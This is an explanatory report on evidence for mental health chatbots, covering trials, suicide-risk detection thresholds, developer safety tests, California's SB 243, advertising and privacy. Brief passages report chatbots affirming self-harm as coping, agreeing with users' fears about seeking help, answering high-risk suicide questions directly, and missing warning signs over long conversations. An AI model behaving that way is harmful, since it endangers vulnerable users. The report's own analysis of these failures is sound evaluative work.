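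Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues tested Kai, a purpose-built chatbot, in a much larger trial, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*. They randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks of Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list. On a scale from 0 to 21, Kai users' final anxiety scores were about two points better than those of either other group. Their depression scores were also two points better than the waiting group's. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

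The raw scores make the anxiety result less impressive. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), which covers 977 students and appears to describe the same trial, reports that average anxiety fell from 7.2 to 6.3 among Kai users and rose from 7.5 to 8.7 in both of the other groups. That rise accounts for more than half of Kai's advantage. The trial ran from April to October 2025, and the war with Iran that June may have made students more anxious. Kai may have helped them cope with a frightening period, which would be valuable, but that differs from curing an anxiety disorder. Because the group therapy did not reduce anxiety, Kai's better result doesn't show that Kai matches effective therapy.

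Very lonely students spent about twice as long using Kai as other students, and their anxiety improved more. In the four-week ChatGPT study, heavy use was associated with worse outcomes. Participants in both studies chose how much to use the chatbot, so the amount of use may not explain the outcomes. Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, so an independent team should repeat the trial. The trial's public registration, the ISRCTN's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion compared to traditional therapeutic approaches*, includes a second experiment comparing Kai with individual therapy, which would be a harder test.

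The longest and largest of these trials has no such conflict of interest. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports results for 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe distress, half of whom were randomly given free access to Mindsurf, an app with a chatbot trained in CBT techniques. Over six months, access improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations. At follow-up, half of the women with access had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those without. Severe depression was also less common among women with access.

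The benefit lasted even though only 36% of the women were still using the app at two months and fewer than 10% at six. The lasting benefit is encouraging because *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites an earlier review that found no substantial benefit from chatbots three months later. Perhaps the women had learned habits they could keep up without the app. But Mindsurf also includes guided exercises and a mood diary, so the trial cannot show how much the chatbot contributed.

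On closely related depression scales, Therabot's users improved by 3.7 points more than people without a chatbot, compared with about 2 points for Kai and about 1.5 for Mindsurf. The larger trials found smaller effects. Small trials often overestimate benefits, but Therabot's users with depression also started with much higher scores than Kai's students, so they had more room to improve. The larger trials are probably a better guide to what many people could expect.

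### When the alternative is no care

Jacobson argues that there are "nowhere near enough providers to go around". In federal surveys, nearly half of American adults with a mental illness report receiving no treatment in the past year. More than 120 million people live in areas the government classifies as short of mental health professionals. Valley News cites a 2025 American Psychological Association survey in which nearly half of psychologists had no openings for new patients, 40% kept a waiting list and more than a third accepted no insurance.

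Jacobson also says that there are 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. If about 50 million Americans have one of these conditions, that ratio implies only about 31,000 providers, but the country has several hundred thousand licensed therapists. The calculation may count only those who can take new patients, or only some professions. Either way, there is a shortage, especially for people who depend on insurance.

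The trials offer some support for the argument that chatbots can reach people outside the health system. Almost three-quarters of the Therabot group were receiving no other treatment. At the FDA's 2025 meeting, Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, said that digital tools are most helpful to people who have no other care. Mindsurf costs about a dollar per user per month at scale.

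Women in Mexico with access to Mindsurf were 35% more likely to have attended psychotherapy in the previous month, perhaps because they felt well enough to arrange it. This is the opposite of the common worry that people will use a chatbot instead of seeing a therapist. It is uncertain whether the same would happen in the United States, where cost and insurance could still stop people who wanted therapy.

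However, an available chatbot is not necessarily an effective one. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial with patients in London who were waiting to start talking therapy, a situation in which a chatbot should be useful. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to Wysa or to no chatbot. Over 12 weeks, average depression scores changed by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Thirty people dropped out, so the trial could have missed a worthwhile benefit. Only 99 of the 625 patients invited agreed to take part, which suggests that many people waiting for a therapist may not want a chatbot.

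Constant availability may also be a drawback. Dominic Candido, a psychologist with 35 years of experience, told Valley News that he deliberately doesn't answer patients' questions at all hours because he thinks "unfettered access" can make people dependent. Heinz considers constant access an advantage because distress often comes at night. Both could be right about different patients, and none of these trials lasted long enough to settle whether constant access helps or harms them.

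Professional groups have been more sceptical than the developers. At the FDA's meeting, Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said in January 2026 that clinically validated chatbots did not yet exist, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*. Both spoke before the Kai and Mindsurf results appeared in April. Those results make it hard to deny that there is good evidence of short-term relief from depression. But they are consistent with Wright's other point, that experts do not agree that a chatbot can replace therapy.

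### Supervision in trials and in everyday use

Researchers choose who enters a trial and usually arrange for someone to respond if a participant is in danger. Someone who opens a chatbot at home may have neither protection. The safeguards differed between the trials:

| Chatbot | People in the trial | Safety checks |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at risk of an eating disorder | Staff read all messages |
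| Kai | 995 distressed students, excluding those with severe psychiatric disorders | Licensed clinicians reviewed messages that software had flagged |
| Mindsurf | 1,964 women with mild to severe distress | Software flagged acute distress, and professionals reviewed some conversations |
| ChatMind | 44 adults not in psychiatric treatment | Software referred users in crisis to helplines |
| ChatGPT | 60 adults not in psychiatric treatment | ChatGPT's built-in safeguards |

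The table's totals for Therabot, Kai and Mindsurf cover everyone in each trial, including the comparison groups, while those for ChatMind and ChatGPT cover only the people assigned to each chatbot.

Staff closely supervised the Therabot trial and intervened over safety 15 times among 106 users in eight weeks or less. At that rate, a million users would require about 140,000 interventions. Few companies could afford to have clinicians read every message, so a product would probably reach the public with less supervision than it had in its trial. When the results came out, Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

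The Mindsurf trial is more reassuring because supervision was lighter and severe symptoms became less common. But its depression questionnaire, the PHQ-8, leaves out the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts, and the researchers could not read the conversations. Only about 980 women had access to the app, so the trial could also have missed a serious harm that affects one user in a thousand.

### Which patients and products the evidence covers

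The evidence is strongest for adults with mild or moderate depression who volunteer to use a purpose-built chatbot for a few weeks or months. The trials in the table included no one under 18, so they cannot show whether chatbots help the younger teenagers whom the AMA particularly wants to protect. They also provide little evidence about people with psychosis, mania or a high risk of suicide, for whom a wrong reply could do the most damage. The Kai trial found no benefit for post-traumatic stress.

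These results support letting companies develop and further test chatbots as treatments for depression in adults, but not treating every fluent chatbot as a therapist. The AMA's conditional ban would fit this evidence better than an absolute ban if companies could realistically complete the FDA's review. Heinz doubts that Therabot will ever complete it, because he thinks the FDA's process suits products that stay the same.

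A good trial result applies only to the product tested. In August 2026, Therabot was still available only to people in approved studies. Valley News found two unrelated products with the same name, including a subscription wellness app, so someone who had read about the Dartmouth trial could sign up for the wrong product.

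## Detecting suicide risk and referring users to help

The AMA wants every chatbot to recognise suicidal thoughts and signs of self-harm, and to refer the user immediately to a hotline or medical care. In developers' own tests, current models respond safely to nearly all single messages about suicide. They make more mistakes over whole conversations, and they often leave out part of the help a clinician would offer. There is little evidence on how often chatbot referrals lead users to get help.

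According to Henry's summary, chatbots would have to identify these risks "reliably", but she gives no standard for reliability. Medical Economics interprets the AMA's request for calming language to mean that a chatbot should not draw a vulnerable user deeper into conversation. In June the AMA also asked for "clear pathways to human care". A chatbot that printed a hotline number after every sad message could arguably meet most of these requirements, so their effect would depend largely on how regulators measure reliability.

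### How a detection system works

Software detects suicide risk from the user's message and as much of the earlier conversation as it takes into account. "I can't do this any more" could be about a tax return or about suicide, and sometimes only an earlier message, possibly from a different conversation, makes clear which. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial solution in which a separate model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some of them presumably contained errors.

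The software then has to estimate the risk. Companies can use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to score how likely a message is to involve suicidal thoughts. They can also rely on the chatbot to assess the risk as it writes the reply. A classifier uses little enough computing power to check every message. The chatbot is probably better at recognising irony or fiction, but sycophancy can affect its risk assessment as much as anything else it writes.

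A company that uses a classifier also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more people in danger but also flags more people who are not. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had let through some content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier had underestimated the content's severity. The company said it was adjusting its thresholds.

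Above the threshold, the system can change the reply, display a referral or do both. OpenAI moves some sensitive conversations to a safer model. On Claude.ai, according to Anthropic's published protocol, users see a banner that directs them to crisis services in their region. In the United States these include the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which people can call or text. The banner also appears when someone asks how to help a friend in distress or works on fiction centred on suicide, so Anthropic has evidently chosen to show it broadly. This detection covers only Anthropic's consumer product, so a company that builds a chatbot on Claude has to arrange its own.

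A few alerts about suicide risk go to other people. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate another adult, who must accept within a week. If the automated system finds a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour, and decide whether to send a notice. The notice gives the general reason for concern but includes no part of the conversation.

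Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can also receive alerts about the teenager's acute distress. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. In September, it said it might contact the authorities about a minor in imminent danger if it could not reach the parents.

### Why most alerts may be false

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate amounted to about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI did not update it in either of its May 2026 posts on crisis safeguards.

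Because these users are such a small share of the total, even an accurate detector will mostly flag other people. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the users who show signs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Both rates are assumptions chosen for illustration. Among a million users, 1,500 would show signs, and the detector would flag 1,425 of them and miss 75. It would also flag 9,985 of the other 998,500. The share of alerts that are correct is then

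1,425 / (1,425 + 9,985) ≈ 12.5%

or about one in eight. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its detector to a medical test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even when it is very accurate.

Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. The detection and false alarm rates in this table are again assumptions:

| Threshold | Users at risk it catches | Others it wrongly flags | Missed users per million | False alarms per million | Correct alerts |
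|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 15 | 49,925 | 3% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 75 | 9,985 | 12% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 300 | about 1,000 | 55% |

The share of alerts that are correct also depends on who uses the product. If 5% of a purpose-built chatbot's users showed signs of suicidal intent, about 83% of alerts at the middle threshold would be correct. If only ten in a million customers using an airline's chatbot did, about one alert in a thousand would be correct. This is a good reason to read the AMA's "all chatbots" as covering those that people could reasonably use for mental health support, which is the test the AMA proposes for privacy.

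An error rate of 1% per user is also much harder to achieve than it sounds, because most systems check many messages from each person. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, and these errors were independent, someone who sent 50 harmless messages in a week would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping the weekly rate at 1% would require an error rate of about 0.02% per message. Companies that report a detector's accuracy should therefore state whether they counted messages, conversations or users.

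The 0.15% figure is also uncertain. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved, and the figure leaves out people who only hint at suicidal intent. If the true share were 0.5%, about one alert in three would be correct at the middle threshold.

### What each mistake costs

When a detector misses a user at risk of suicide, the chatbot may still recognise the danger and offer help. If it doesn't, it replies as it would to someone who is safe, possibly with information that is dangerous to give a suicidal person. In the worst case, the user dies after a conversation in which the chatbot never suggested help.

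A false alarm does little harm if it only displays a hotline number. But a user who wants to talk about grief may feel dismissed, and people who see the number often will probably stop noticing it, as they do with security warnings. Notifying a parent by mistake is much more serious, because it can reveal something a teenager had good reason to keep private, and the teenager may confide in nobody the next time. An unnecessary police visit could put a distressed person in danger.

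It makes sense to use a low threshold for showing a helpline and a much higher one for contacting anybody else. Human review helps with deciding whether to contact someone but is too expensive for deciding when to show a helpline. At the middle threshold, 800 million users would produce about 9.1 million alerts a week. If each took five minutes to review, the company would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI limits the work by sending only cases that appear serious to what it calls a small team. A law that set one threshold for every response would force companies either to alert families far too often or to show the helpline too rarely.

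### Tests of single replies

A good reply refuses to give dangerous information, takes the person seriously, asks directly about suicidal thoughts, and offers practical help. Asking does not appear to plant the idea. Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people asked about suicide.

One of the best-known tests measured only whether chatbots answered a question directly. Ryan McBain of RAND and his colleagues wrote 30 hypothetical questions about suicide, and clinicians sorted them into five levels of risk. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini every question 100 times each, for 9,000 replies in all. According to HealthDay (2025), the chatbots generally did well with questions at the very high and very low risk levels.

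The chatbots were much less consistent on questions between the lowest and highest risk levels. 404 Media reported that ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions, the second-highest level, 78% of the time, while chatbots hesitated over some questions from people seeking therapeutic help. A direct answer is not always harmful, since a researcher or a worried parent could ask the same question. But the result suggests that the chatbots reacted to the most obvious wording and were poor at distinguishing the levels of risk that clinicians saw. All three companies have since replaced the models in the study.

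*DistressBench* (2026) is a more demanding test of newer models. It scores replies from 25 leading models against criteria specific to each scenario. A model drafted many of the criteria from clinicians' notes, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of those drafts and added 1,731 criteria of their own.

The most common failure was incomplete help. Among conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, 35.3% lacked at least one step that the clinician had specified, such as naming a suitable crisis service. This is a strict standard, since a model that took each of four required steps with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, would miss at least one about 34% of the time. Some of the missing steps may also have mattered little. The finding is still directly relevant to the AMA's request, because a chatbot can detect the danger and fail to get the person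 to the right service.

Chatbots can also withdraw from a conversation too early. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) summarises a study by Santos and colleagues (2025) in which four licensed mental health professionals defined five behaviours of a safe response. Few of the six models tested, which included ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open. Judd and colleagues (2025) found that one open-source model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as a user showed more signs of suicide risk, contrary to clinical practice.

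The AMA wants chatbots to calm users without encouraging dependence, which is harder when a user may be suicidal. A chatbot that gives a crisis line number and ends the conversation avoids encouraging dependence but leaves a frightened person alone. A sensible rule would let it keep talking while the user decides whether to call, as long as every reply supports getting help from a person.

### Tests of whole conversations

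Signs of suicide risk can be spread across several messages. A user might mention losing a job, then a week of bad sleep, and only later ask a question that would seem harmless from anyone else. In November 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab reported on tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Testers posed as teenagers and used teen accounts where companies offered them. The chatbots often responded well to explicit mentions of suicide or self-harm, but in longer, more realistic conversations they missed signs of illness that the testers had scattered across several messages. Common Sense Media judged all four unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. Because the testers were looking for failures, their results cannot be used to estimate how often the chatbots fail in ordinary use.

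Later studies found the same weakness with more systematic methods. The average score in *DistressBench* was 74.2% for single messages and 68.5% for conversations of several turns. The researchers could not explain the gap because the clinicians did not agree well enough about individual turns. A preregistered study by Kalinich and colleagues (2026), cited in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), also found that models got worse at detecting suicidal thoughts, relative to clinicians, as a conversation went on. Preregistration means publishing the study plan in advance, which makes it harder to select only the results that fit.

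Developers also publish their own figures. Anthropic's September 2026 system card, a report that accompanies a new model, covers Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic has since replaced with Fable 5.2. When a single message suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, Fable 5.1 replied harmlessly 99.3% of the time without extra instructions and 100% of the time on Claude.ai. It refused almost no harmless requests on the same subject.

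For longer conversations, Anthropic's experts describe a simulated user's personality, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays the part. A conversation passes only if the tested model responds appropriately throughout. The scores depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation:

| Model | Passed on Claude.ai | Passed without a system prompt | Difference in points |
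|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 100% | 58% | 42 |
| Fable 5.1 | 94% | 60% | 34 |
| Sonnet 5 | 90% | 63% | 27 |
| Opus 5 | 90% | 69% | 21 |
| Mythos 5 | Not offered there | 54% | Unknown |

The drop from 99% for single messages to 60% for conversations could occur even if the model doesn't get worse as a conversation goes on. A model with a constant 97.5% chance of replying well would get through 20 replies without a mistake only 60% of the time. Either way, one bad reply in a long conversation could harm the user. The margins of error, which run from 9 to 14 points without a system prompt, are too wide to rank these models with any confidence.

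Anthropic's staff reported that Fable 5.1 sometimes implied that self-harm was a way of coping, or agreed too readily with a user's fears about seeking help. These statements always came in replies that discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support. But the model was more likely than Mythos 5 to ask directly about suicidal thoughts, and it didn't promise that a crisis line would keep everything confidential. Before launch, Anthropic rewrote part of the Claude.ai system prompt to reduce these mistakes.

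Other companies can build chatbots on Claude with their own system prompts, and Anthropic only encourages them to add safeguards comparable to those on Claude.ai. Because the system prompt affects how the model responds, a start-up could sell a mental health app that handles a crisis worse than Claude.ai does, even though both use the same model. Congress would do better to require tests of the finished product than to rely on the model developer's figures.

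In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a new version of GPT-5 complied with the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. It also estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. The company deliberately chose hard cases, so ordinary users would see fewer failures than these scores suggest. But OpenAI wrote the standards, and an automated system did the scoring. When clinicians judged replies about mental health, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so small improvements in such scores are hard to interpret.

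In May 2026 OpenAI reported that its new safeguards had increased safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several conversations. It didn't give the starting rates, so the 50% increase could have been a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. In September OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when the danger emerged from context, and applied limits for users under 18 more consistently.

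Newer models are not always safer, however. In an analysis published by Simula, a Norwegian research institute, researchers concluded from Anthropic's system card that Mythos 5 handled self-harm risks less well than its predecessor. They thought Anthropic had downplayed the decline under a reassuring headline, and they found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Any rule that relies on testing should therefore require repeat tests for each new model and include the pass rate for whole conversations in the results.

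### California's SB 243

California has already made part of the AMA's request law. SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but exempts some, including those used only for customer service. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, the law may cover general-purpose chatbots as well as companion ones.

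The law bars a company from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless the company has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the details on its website. Anthropic's protocol is the kind of document the law describes, but it gives no accuracy figures for the company's detection systems.

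From 1 July 2027, companies must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must give the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data. There are no statewide figures yet for judging whether the law has worked.

Even then, the reports may not settle the question, because the number of referrals is a poor measure of accuracy. At the middle threshold, a company with a million users would issue 11,410 referrals a week if it counted one per flagged user. Another company could report the same number after flagging users at random. Companies would also need to report how many users they have and ask clinicians to check a sample of conversations.

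In the example, the detector misses 75 people among the about 989,000 it does not flag. Clinicians who read the conversations of 10,000 unflagged people, chosen at random, would probably find one missed case or none. They would learn more by reading mostly conversations that scored just below the threshold, plus a smaller random sample in case the detector misses some kinds of warning altogether.

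SB 243 also lets people sue if a violation injures them. They can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. Families therefore need not wait for a regulator to act or rely only on the older legal theories in the suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies. The provision also gives companies a reason to set very low thresholds for showing a helpline, since missing a suicidal user could lead to a lawsuit and showing an unnecessary helpline almost never would. Low thresholds are acceptable for a helpline banner, but it would be a mistake to attach the same liability to alerting parents or the police.

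### Whether referrals lead people to help

A referral helps only if the person uses it and the service is good. According to Particle News, the AMA's letters cite a finding that 58% of users did not follow up with a clinician. That matches the figure from KFF's poll, which did not separate out people in crisis, so it cannot show what happens after a chatbot refers someone in crisis.

The evidence on hotlines is moderately encouraging. Gould and colleagues (2007), in *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes*, assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to US crisis lines and followed up with 380 of them some weeks later. Callers became less suicidal during the call, and their hopelessness and psychological pain continued to ease afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so some callers might have improved anyway. The callers had also decided to call for themselves, which someone who has just seen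 a hotline banner may not be ready to do.

A trial on Koko, an online peer-support app, comes closer to the situation of a chatbot user. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) used classifiers to identify people in crisis from their posts. Only about 22% said they were very likely to use the crisis services the app offered. Common reasons for not using them were just wanting to chat and having thoughts that were too intense. The trial randomly assigned some users to a short automated exchange that addressed such reasons. Several hours later, those users were 23% more likely to report having used a crisis service. Fewer than half of the participants answered the follow-up, and those who did may have been more willing than the rest.

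The trial suggests that what a chatbot writes around the hotline number matters. A chatbot could ask what makes calling difficult, explain what happens on a call, or point out that the user can text. Companies could randomly vary this wording to test it, and crisis services could count the contacts from each version without sharing anyone's identity. Taps on a banner would be easier to count but would include people who closed the page before speaking to anyone.

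OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, and his case is a reason not to treat repeated referral as success. After the second or third ignored referral, the chatbot could try something else, such as asking whom the user trusts and helping to write that person a message. Trusted Contact goes further, because its notice can bring someone to the user even if the user never calls a hotline. But the user must set it up beforehand, and some of the people at greatest risk have nobody to nominate.

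## Limiting advertising and protecting private conversations

If an adult tells a consumer chatbot that she is depressed, the company can usually store the message, let staff read it and use it to train new models. Federal law also does not specifically prohibit the company from using the message to choose an advertisement. The AMA's requests would close much of this gap in legal protection, but they have two weaknesses. The AMA asks Congress only to "discourage" most advertising, and limits on keeping conversations conflict with the safety monitoring it also wants.

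The AMA's stated principle is stricter than its requests to Congress. Henry reports the AMA's view that no way of making money should influence care-related guidance in a chatbot people use for mental health support. But the AMA asks Congress to ban only advertisements that target minors or appear in chatbots engaging with minors. Other advertisements would be discouraged and would need labels. A statute can't easily discourage something, so Congress would have to decide which advertising practices to ban. The AMA also proposes a ban on sharing data with outside trackers, which would protect minors more strongly than adults.

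### How advertising could exploit distress

A sponsor could influence a chatbot's advice. If a supplement maker paid for a mention whenever a user complained of poor sleep, a depressed user might buy the supplement instead of seeing a doctor. Even if no sponsor asks for it, a company that earns money per click has a reason to prefer replies that leave users wanting to buy something. OpenAI began selling advertisements by the click on 21 April 2026, the day before the AMA's letters. Battelle (2026), in *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale*, argues that OpenAI will have to modify its products if its advertisements perform worse than its competitors'. This is plausible, but Battelle does not show that advertising has changed ChatGPT's replies.

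A company can also target ads at distressed users without changing the chatbot's advice. In 2017 The Australian reported on a leaked Facebook document that described how the company could tell when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook denied offering advertisers tools to target people by emotional state. A chatbot company would have to infer less, because users often state their feelings outright.

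The AMA's labelling rule doesn't stop companies from targeting people with clearly labelled advertisements because they are desperate. Its ban on sharing data with outside firms doesn't prevent this either when the chatbot company selects the advertisements itself, as OpenAI does.

### Advertisements in ChatGPT and its rivals

In 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *OpenAI's New Business Model*, 2026). OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026. The ads usually appear below a reply, on the Free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan.

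According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, software separate from the chat model chooses each advertisement, based partly on its relevance to the conversation and the advertiser's bid. The software uses the current conversation even when personalisation is off, and can also use past conversations and memories when it is on. Advertisers receive total views and clicks, and OpenAI says they never see the conversations.

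Advertisers can also upload lists of people to target, according to *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026), which describes a test in which 404 Media bought two advertisements. The lists can contain email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI matches to its users. At least 25,000 users must match before OpenAI will target them. This minimum stops advertisers from singling out one person, but a large therapy company could meet it, and its customer list would reveal who had sought treatment. OpenAI would have to check where such lists come from.

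OpenAI's *Ad policies* prohibit advertisements in conversations about a user's mental health distress, loneliness, grief or unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. That covers much of what the AMA wants, but OpenAI has already loosened its rules. At launch, OpenAI said no advertisement could appear near health topics. In April it stopped automatically excluding conversations that ask for medical advice, though it still excludes sensitive ones. Under the policy, a passing reference to a sensitive subject does not necessarily exclude a conversation, so someone who mentions feeling low while planning a holiday might see an advertisement.

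OpenAI has opened ChatGPT to some US health advertisers, including hospitals and sellers of medical tests and dietary supplements, and approves them case by case. In November, a WebMD business began offering to run ChatGPT advertising for health systems, as Pennic (2026) reports in *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems*.

Outsiders can't readily tell whether the exclusions work. SE Ranking, which sells software for tracking advertisements, ran 50,006 commercial prompts through ChatGPT in July 2026. Advertisements appeared on 28.69% of the healthcare prompts, slightly above the overall rate of 25.94%. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* rightly warns that these were shopping-style queries, so the result does not show that the safeguards failed. Advertisers can't check either, because OpenAI matches advertisements to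 queries that its own system writes and that advertisers cannot see, as Southern (2026) explains in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. This protects users' words but means only OpenAI can measure how often an advertisement appears beside a conversation about depression.

Congress could ban such ad placements and require companies to publish their error rates. A detector for this purpose could use a very low threshold, because a false alarm only means that the company shows one fewer advertisement.

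The AMA's wording on minors is imprecise. Read literally, a ban on advertising in "chatbots engaging with minors" would remove all advertisements from ChatGPT, which accepts users from the age of 13. A ban limited to conversations with minors would be close to OpenAI's current practice. OpenAI shows no advertisements to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, based on their stated age and a prediction from their behaviour. But predictions can be wrong, and OpenAI also refers to advertisements for people who are not logged in, whose age it cannot judge from an account.

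Google shows advertisements in AI Mode, its conversational search, but had none in the Gemini app in spring 2026, according to ARY News' *Google considers adding ads to Gemini app after search AI testing*. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of advertising. Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its assistant to choose advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, although the company says it leaves out health topics. A law that covered only advertisements inside a chatbot would not apply to this practice.

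These exclusions are mostly voluntary. The FTC can act against a company that breaks its promise, but a company can usually change the promise for future conversations. OpenAI has revised its advertising policy seven times since March, which is a good reason to put the main limits into law.

### When HIPAA applies

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law of 1996, binds health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle patient information for them. A woman who opens ChatGPT on her own phone is dealing with none of these, so HIPAA does not protect what she types about her depression, even though it protects her doctor's notes about it.

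HIPAA applies if a patient's clinic gives her a chatbot and hires a company to run it. The clinic must sign a contract that limits what the company can do with her information. If she downloads her medical records and gives them to a chatbot of her choice, HIPAA does not protect that copy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), ChatGPT Health opened to US adults in July 2026, so many more people may now do this.

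Suppose the woman writes that she has been depressed since her divorce and has stopped taking her medication. Different laws govern her message depending on how she got the chatbot:

| What happens to the message | A chatbot she chose herself | A chatbot her clinic provides |
|---|---|---|
| The company stores it | State privacy laws, and company promises that the FTC can enforce | HIPAA's security rules |
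| The company trains a model on it | The same laws and promises | HIPAA, which generally requires her permission or the removal of identifying details |
| Staff read it | The same laws and promises | HIPAA, which limits access to what the work requires |
| An advertiser receives it | The FTC Act, and stricter laws in some states | HIPAA, which generally requires her written permission |
| A court demands it | Ordinary rules of evidence | HIPAA's conditions on disclosure, and any privilege covering her treatment |
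| It leaks | State breach laws, and sometimes an FTC rule on health records | HIPAA's rule on notifying patients |

### From storage to staff review

The best comparison of what companies do with such messages is *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI appeared to keep conversations indefinitely. Google kept them for 18 months by default, but for three years if human reviewers had seen them. Anthropic kept them for 30 days if the user had refused to let them be used for training, and otherwise for five years.

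All six companies appeared to train on consumers' conversations by default, while business customers were usually exempt. Only Microsoft described removing names, addresses and similar details before training. Even with those removed, the story of the woman's divorce could identify her. King and colleagues also found that four of the companies appeared to train on children's conversations. The study cannot show what the companies did, since a policy often states only what a company "may" do.

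If the woman later deletes her message, the company cannot easily remove the message's influence from a model it has already trained. The FTC has forced three companies to delete the personal data they misused and the algorithms they built from it, but none was a large chatbot developer.

People may also read the message. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI employs hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies to real users. The contractors do not see usernames, and a filter is meant to remove personal details, but it makes mistakes. They also sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier conversations that includes where the person may live. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote.

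Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it told users about human review of their conversations, and pointed to a help page only after publication. King and colleagues had already found human review mentioned in OpenAI's documents in 2025, but it was in one of at least six documents, where few users would look. But ending human review would have a drawback, because the contractors also train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic.

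### Sharing, legal demands and leaks

The FTC alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling company, had promised users privacy but gave their email addresses and information from its intake questionnaire to Facebook, Snapchat and other companies. In 2023 BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million for refunds and to stop sharing health data for advertising. A year later, the FTC brought a similar case against Cerebral, a telehealth company that had sent the data of nearly 3.2 million people to outside firms through tracking tools.

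BetterHelp had hashed many of the addresses, which means converting each into a string of characters. The same address always produces the same string, so a company that already knows the address can recognise it. OpenAI shares hashed email addresses, IP addresses and cookie identifiers, but not conversations, with marketing partners to promote its own products. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reports that OpenAI switched on this sharing for free users in April 2026. A match reveals little about a ChatGPT user, but it would reveal much more about someone who had signed up for a depression app. The AMA's flat ban on sharing with trackers is therefore most valuable for purpose-built chatbots.

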